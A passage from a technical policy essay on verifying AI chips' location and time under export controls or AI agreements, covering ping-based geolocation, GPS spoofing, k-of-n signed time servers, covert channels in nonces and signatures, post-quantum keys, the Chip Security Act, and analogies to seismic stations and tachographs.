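The server can do the timing while the chip enforces the boundary. The chip sends its own nonce with its timed reply, and if the reply is fast enough, the server returns a signed permit for that nonce. The chip needs no clock to check the permit, and a Prover that withholds the permit stops its own chip. The permit could include a work allowance, as in the licensing schemes described earlier. The Prover could then move the chip and keep using the remaining allowance, unless the allowance disappeared when the power went off, as it does in Petrie's off-switch. A chip unplugged and shipped abroad would then need a new permit on arrival. Petrie's security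 blocks hold no secret keys, so another part of the chip would have to sign the reply and confirm that the nonces came from the chip's own security blocks.

US Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of legislation on chip tracking, describes a third arrangement in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. A trusted module at a known place near the GPUs sends each one a challenge, which the GPU quickly signs. Foster says NVIDIA inspected and approved a data centre in Singapore that was empty within a few weeks.

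Putting the module nearby shortens the trip, but signing then accounts for most of the measured delay. A chip that takes a millisecond to sign could be 150 km from the module, even if the two are meant to be in the same room. The module is also in the Prover's building, so its clock needs the same protection as any local clock. The Verifier must also make sure that nobody moves the module along with the chips.

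### Why satellite positioning doesn't solve the problem

Satellite positioning could in principle locate a chip much more precisely, to within about 3 to 100 metres. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time of sending. The receiver compares this with the arrival time on its own clock, which may be wrong by an unknown amount b. For each satellite,

speed of light × (arrival time − sending time) = distance + speed of light × b.

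The receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock's error, so it needs signals from four satellites. Because this gives it the time as well as its position, a cheap clock is good enough.

However, the signals are weak and often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* They are also easy to fake, and IAPS puts the cost as low as about $200.

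Authenticating the signals is not enough, because the receiver calculates the position of the antenna, which may be far from the chip. A Prover could leave an antenna on a roof in the permitted country and send everything it receives to a chip abroad. Every signal would arrive late by the same amount, perhaps 20 milliseconds. Adding 20 milliseconds to every arrival time only increases b, so the receiver would treat the delay as an error in its own clock and report the position of the roof.

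To detect this, the chip would need an independent clock accurate to within a few milliseconds. Galileo's authentication service tolerates an error of up to about half a minute, so it would not detect this. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests adding authenticated Galileo signals to delay checks for data centres near a border. The signals would make a location harder to fake but would not replace the timed round trip.

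### Accuracy and cost

IAPS's report is the starting point for most later proposals. It estimates that delay-based checks are precise to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the method and the servers, and concludes that software alone could add them to existing chips. It acknowledges that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could manipulate the results, and recommends combining the checks with a central register of chips. The register would record where each chip should be, so the server would only have to test that one claim.

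Later work has located machines fairly accurately when nobody was cheating. *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmark servers, and another that reached similar precision in the United States with 450. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tested the method on a rented machine with NVIDIA B200 chips. Round-trip times to a few landmarks ruled out 9 of 11 false locations. Measurements from 169 probes then placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed site and ruled out all 11. The probes measured the distance to the machine as a whole, not to a particular chip.

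A location check with an error of 44 km can show that a chip is in the right country, unless the chip is close to a border, but it cannot show whether the chip is in the declared building or another one across the city. An AI agreement that requires chips to stay at declared sites would therefore also need inspections.

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites the same report for under $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The server figure matches Transformer's report of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The higher estimate is more realistic for a worldwide network, and a company like NVIDIA could still easily afford it.

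The most recent assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026, is more reserved. It compares the verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability of several ways to locate chips. It concludes that the best option is a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, at a cost that would be "feasible but non-trivial". The system should produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, according to the paper, but the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

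CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That party would then control the clocks.

Inspections can also be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they set up non-working copies of the servers, with labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to find. A copy without a working chip could not have answered a signed ping. But an inspector could catch something a ping would miss, by opening a casing and finding that a decoy was answering for a chip that had gone.

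Scher and Thiergart estimate that ping-based tracking would take two to four years to introduce. They add that location would matter much less if every chip contained a strong verification module, since the limits would then apply wherever the chip was.

### The Chip Security Act

The first large-scale use of location checks will probably be for US export controls, not for an international agreement. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted them to a prohibited country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

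The committee's version does not require pings. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections. Commerce would have a year after enactment to impose one, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman argues that this is too slow and that inspections should be random so that owners have no time to prepare.

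The committee's version would also have companies report to the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after allowing time for repairs. This suits a check in which a slow or missing reply doesn't prove diversion, because companies would have to report the failure even without that proof.

The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Interest in chip controls grew in November 2026. Lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for the defence bill, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

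NVIDIA has been developing its own software that estimates a chip's location from the delay to servers that NVIDIA runs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that the software will appear first on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Customers can choose whether to use it, which may suit data centres that want to track their own equipment, but a smuggler would leave it off.

The industry's main objection to mandatory tracking is that it might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But NVIDIA's representatives privately told Foster that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA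 did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 prototype supports Foster's account that tracking is technically possible, but it does not show how well the check would work against a smuggler with private cables.

Some also object that tracking would create a security risk or scare off foreign customers. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (Nellis and Martina) reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors, and that NVIDIA denies there are any. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters of the bill reply that a ping reveals nothing about what a chip is computing, and that better tracking would let the United States sell chips more freely to trusted countries. They expect tracking to be accurate to about 50 miles (80 km).

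Trade associations also point out that many data centres have no outside connection, so their chips could not answer a ping. The bill's supporters reply that these sites could use audits or certificates from a US company instead. Those methods satisfy the law, but unlike a ping, they could be faked with paperwork.

No location check would stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a permitted country. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, addresses that problem.

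The supporters also quote a clause that prevents the Act from being read as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. The Act could therefore require checks timed by a server, but not chips that lock themselves when they cross a boundary. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect.

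## What must be trusted when the time comes from outside?

The Prover has no access to a landmark server's clock. Signed time messages similarly let rate limits and waiting periods use a clock outside the Prover's control, but both sides must then trust the signers, the route the messages take and the mathematics behind the signatures.

### The parts on the chip

| Part | Local calendar clock | Signed time | If it fails, the Prover can |
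|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate oscillator | Needed | Not needed | Make the clock run fast or slow |
| Battery | Needed | Not needed | Stop the clock by cutting the power |
| Protected memory for the date | Needed | Needed for published dates | Return to an earlier date |
| First setting of the date | Needed | Not needed | Start from a wrong date |
| Heat and voltage sensors | Needed at all times | Needed while the chip is on | Distort the clock or disrupt a check |
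| Signature checker | Needed if someone sets the clock remotely | Needed | Forge dates |
| Nonce source | Needed if someone sets the clock remotely | Needed for most uses | Reuse old replies |
| Work counter | Needed for rate limits | Needed for rate limits and licences | Hide work |

The signature checker is the largest circuit that signed time requires. The one in Petrie's off-switch takes about 36,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. A module that accepts signed licences or updates already has a checker, so signed time adds little more than the time servers' public keys and a place to store the latest date. A rate limit needs a work counter however the module gets the time.

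Nobody seems to have published the size of a complete tamper-resistant calendar clock for an AI chip. SiTime's small temperature-compensated oscillator occupies 1.2 mm² of circuit board, and the same area of an H100 could hold almost 3,000 of Petrie's security blocks. But assurance is a harder problem than board space. Auditors can compare a digital circuit with its published layout, but they have to test an oscillator and a battery across a range of temperatures and allow for ageing.

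Signed time also permits a simpler casing, because the device then needs no battery for a calendar clock. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures that need no battery either, because they derive a secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in their walls, and breaking the mesh changes the key. Deriving the key may take seconds, which could be too slow against some attacks unless the casing also has active sensors.

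The local clock has the advantage that, once it is set correctly, a signer who later lies or falls silent cannot change its reading unless the module accepts corrections.

### Signers who lie

Suppose a time server signs a date one year ahead. Under a rate limit, the chip immediately receives a year's credit. If the chip also has a licence that ends within that year, the licence lapses at once. The module stores the latest date it has accepted, so it ignores messages with the correct date until the real date catches up. The chip receives no further credit during that year, which brings its average back to the limit, but by then the Prover may have finished a forbidden training run.

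A cap of one day's credit per message would limit the damage from a single mistake. It would not stop a signer working with the Prover, because that signer could send 365 messages in quick succession, each dated a day later than the last.

A date that is too early does less harm. The module already has a later one, so it ignores the message and the chip gets no new credit. One message with the correct date fixes this. A signer who always sends old dates has the same effect as one who sends nothing.

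An agreement between rivals can spread the risk over several signers. Suppose there are 2f + 1 of them and at most f are dishonest. The module sorts their dates from latest to earliest and accepts the one in position f + 1, which is the median if all the dates have arrived. At least one of the f + 1 signers who gave that date or a later one must be honest, so the date can't be ahead of the true time.

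With five signers, f is 2. If two dishonest signers give the date as 1 June and the other three give 1 March, the third-latest date is 1 March. It is still 1 March if the two dishonest signers give 1 January or no date at all.

The module must use the date at a fixed position, here the third-latest, rather than the median of the dates it receives, because the Prover decides which dates arrive. If the Prover delivered the two false dates and only one honest one, the median would be 1 June, but the third-latest date would still be 1 March.

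This is close to a rule that Petrie and Aarne propose for updating the module's software, under which k of n approved parties must sign each update. Their sample code counts only one valid signature from each signer. For time, the module would accept the kth-latest signed date. It would then take k dishonest signers to push the date ahead, and n − k + 1 signers could stop the chip by refusing to sign.

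| Signers (n) | Position accepted (k) | Signers needed to push the date ahead | Refusals needed to stop the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Two rival states are not enough to sign the time securely. If either signature is enough, the Prover's own government can give its chips extra credit. If the chip needs both signatures, the rival can stop the chip by refusing to sign. A neutral third signer helps, but either state can get its way by winning over that signer. Adding more signers makes no difference if they vote in blocs, so two signers from each alliance and one neutral party amount to three signers.

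The rule for updates matters just as much. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change who approves later updates, and such an update could presumably also replace the time signers. Requiring four of five signatures on a date gives little protection if three of the same five parties can rewrite the module's software.

### Silence as an off-switch

Whoever supplies the time can stop the chips by withholding it. The Verifier cannot give up this power without weakening the rate limit, because a chip can't distinguish a signer's refusal to send the time from a cable that the Prover has cut. If chips kept running when the signer refused, the Prover could also keep them running by cutting the cable.

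A government might accept limits on training and still object to this, because its hospitals, banks and armed forces may come to rely on the same chips, and a rival could threaten to stop signing during a trade dispute or a war. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification mechanisms that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. With signed time, a shutdown happens without anyone's approval as soon as enough signers refuse. Requiring several parties to agree on a shutdown therefore means setting k low enough that no single state can cause one by refusing to sign.

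A reserve of work gives the owner time to respond. If 100,000 chips are each limited to 10¹⁴ operations a second, a starting allowance of one week lets them run at the permitted rate for a week without receiving any messages. It also lets the Prover do up to 6 × 10²⁴ operations at any speed the chips can reach. If the ceiling for a training run is 10²⁵ operations, an allowance longer than about 11.6 days would be enough for a forbidden run.

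Petrie's backup routes for a broken cable, such as satellite links and hand-carried storage devices, don't help when the signers refuse to sign. Petrie also considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the signing keys, which would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Having several signers also reduces this danger, because the chips keep running as long as k keys survive.

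Published dates give the signers less leverage than individual replies. If every chip uses the same daily message, a state that refuses to sign it may stop its own chips too, and any friendly country can pass on a copy. But published dates let the Prover save up messages and exceed the cap on bursts, so the rate-limit scheme described earlier uses nonces. A reply to a nonce goes to one chip, so the signer can refuse that chip alone.

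A relay could combine the two. It would hash nonces from clusters in many countries into a single value, as Roughtime servers do when they batch requests, and the signers would sign that value once. The signers could not tell whose chips were waiting, so they would have to serve everyone or no one. Different parties would have to run several relays, because any one relay could leave a cluster out.

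The agreement would also need written rules on when signing may stop. It could require the signers to continue until a named body finds a violation or the Prover refuses an inspection, and require public notice before they stop. The chips would still be rate-limited during the notice period, so the Verifier would lose little by waiting. Requests sent through public relays would leave a record, which would help show whether a signer had refused a request or never received it.

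If the signers signed next year's dates now and left them with a neutral bank in case of a dispute, anyone who got hold of them early could pass off a future date as the current one.

### Hidden messages

The Prover may fear that time requests could leak its secrets. If 100,000 chips each send a 16-byte nonce every hour, 38 megabytes leave the site each day, and leaking a one-terabyte model at that rate would take 71 years. Petrie's off-switch, which uses thousands of nonces per chip, could leak the same model in about two months of daily renewals.

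Hashing all the requests together inside the data centre cuts the traffic to 32 bytes an hour, which is still enough to carry an encryption key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* lists nonces and precise timestamps among the data that nobody can verify, and suggests checking how much of it leaves.

The same paper has the Prover and the Verifier generate random numbers jointly, so that neither can hide a message in them. For time requests, the module and the Prover could do this as follows:

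1. The module picks a random number and gives the Prover its hash.
2. The Prover picks its own random number and gives it to the module.
3. The module reveals its number, and the two numbers combined become the nonce.
4. The Prover checks the revealed number against the hash, recomputes the nonce and lets the request out only if it matches.

The module cannot choose the result because it commits to its number before seeing the Prover's. The hash hides the module's number until step 3, so the Prover cannot predict the result.

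Cankaya and colleagues would prepare such numbers in bulk to avoid delays. That would be a mistake for time requests, because a Prover that learned June's nonce in January could obtain a reply in January and save it for June. The module can prepare many hashes in advance, but it must not reveal each number until the request is due to leave.

A compromised module could still leak a little information by failing whenever it got an unsuitable number, so the Prover should watch for unusual failure rates.

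Signatures can also carry hidden messages, a problem that first came up in arms control. In 1978 the United States considered a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Sensors would send signed messages that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the signatures could carry hidden information. Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so a sensor could have revealed which silo it was in.

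Many signature schemes use a new random number for each signature. A dishonest signer can hide ten bits in a signature by trying about a thousand random numbers until the signature ends in those bits. A time request avoids this because it does not need a signature, but the module's reports and logs do.

Incoming messages could activate a hidden function in the module. Fixed formats leave less room for a hidden trigger. For example, a date given to the microsecond has room for about 32 hidden bits, which rounding to the hour removes. The signature on the date could still carry a hidden signal, but if every country receives the same message, the signer cannot use it to single out one cluster.

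The timing of messages can also carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a sender could hide up to 19 bits in every 10 milliseconds of traffic on a fast link by varying the number of packets, so their gateway re-times the packets. A data centre could avoid a similar leak by sending one request at the same minute of every hour, whether or not its chips need it. The module should reveal its random number only when the request is sent, or the wait before sending will count as part of the round trip.

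Some sites will refuse any link. An inspector who visits weekly could take a nonce away and bring back the signed reply on the next visit. The latest signed time would then be two weeks old just before each visit, so the cluster in the earlier example would need a starting allowance of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the ceiling. If the inspector brought a portable signing device, the module could get its reply during the visit, no nonce would leave the building, and a week's allowance would be enough. The device's key should be valid only during the visit, since the Prover might try to copy it.

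### Keys that must outlast their algorithm

A public key fixed in a chip's circuits, as in Petrie's off-switch, permanently ties the chip to one signature algorithm. Petrie's main design uses elliptic curves, as does Roughtime's Ed25519, so the two are equally vulnerable to quantum computers.

A threat may also come sooner. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards body, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had told journalists that the discovery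 was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

The public therefore can't tell whether elliptic-curve signatures are among the affected algorithms. If they are, and someone turns the weakness into a practical attack, a Prover could sign its own dates and licences without opening a casing. The same forgery might work on every chip that uses the same key.

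The US National Security Agency singled out this kind of hardware on 2 December, warning that signature algorithms in firmware and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update, so owners may have to replace the devices. Its release, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, recommends buying systems with spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to switch algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single algorithm.

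Post-quantum signatures take more space. The smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main standard for them, has signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. The extra size hardly matters for one message an hour, but storing a whole ML-DSA signature in ordinary on-chip memory takes about 116,000 transistors, almost three times as many as Petrie's entire security block.

ML-DSA's security also relies on a fairly new area of mathematics, the study of structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems of this type. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack's advantage appears only for lattices far larger than those in the standards, and advises current users to change nothing for now.

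CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, agrees that the standards are not broken but expects the attack to improve. It recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its researchers have already used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme.

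Signatures built only from hash functions look better suited to a time service. NIST approved two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, in 2020. Each key can sign only a limited number of messages, but a key that can sign a million would last almost 120 years at one an hour. Checking a signature is mostly repeated hashing, and compact circuits for a standard hash function need about 10,000 gates, roughly as many as Petrie's elliptic-curve checker. The signer must never use the same part of the key twice, though, which complicates Petrie's advice to keep several backups, because each backup would need its own share of the signatures.

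A chip could require two signatures based on different mathematics, so a forger would have to break both. Petrie goes further by mixing several types of security block on each chip, including some that share a secret key with the authority and some that use no cryptography.

Replaceable keys would avoid the lifetime problem, but the module has to verify each replacement. Anyone who breaks the old algorithm before the switch can sign a forged update. Petrie and Aarne therefore want quantum-resistant signatures on updates, and note that AI may speed up quantum computing. A cautious design would build a hash-based key for verifying updates into the circuits and keep the time servers' keys in replaceable firmware.

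### Seismic stations and lorries

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories is largely complete. The host country runs each station, even though the station might detect that country's own tests. Analysts locate an explosion by comparing when its waves reached different stations, so a clock that is one second wrong can shift the estimated location by several kilometres.

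Seismic stations take their time from GPS, sign their data and send them to a centre in Vienna, which shares them with the member states. The data are not encrypted, so the host country can read what leaves its territory. Fields in the data show whether someone has opened the equipment, whether the GPS receiver has lost its signal, when the clock last synchronised and how far off it was. If the signal fails, the station keeps time with its own oscillator, and analysts can see how long ago the clock was last corrected.

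The United States, which has signed but not ratified the treaty, runs GPS. Other members can accept this partly because everyone nearby receives the same signal, so a false time aimed at one station would be hard to hide. Large earthquakes provide another check, since every station's record of them has to fit the others. A chip in a data centre has no similar shared event to check its clock against.

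Tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel, are a closer match for the Prover's situation because the haulage company owns the device and may profit from a false record. The European Union's rules for the first digital models allowed the clock to drift by at most two seconds a day. Users could correct it by at most one minute, no more than once a week. Only an approved workshop with a special card could make larger changes, and it had to inspect the device at least every two years. A company that moved the clock a full minute in the same direction every week would shift it by 52 minutes in a year. Newer models also set their clocks from satellite signals.

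Drivers who cheat have often put a magnet on the gearbox sensor instead of tampering with the clock, so that the tachograph records a moving lorry as parked. The EU responded by requiring a second, independent signal of motion. Under an AI agreement, the equivalent target would be the work counter.
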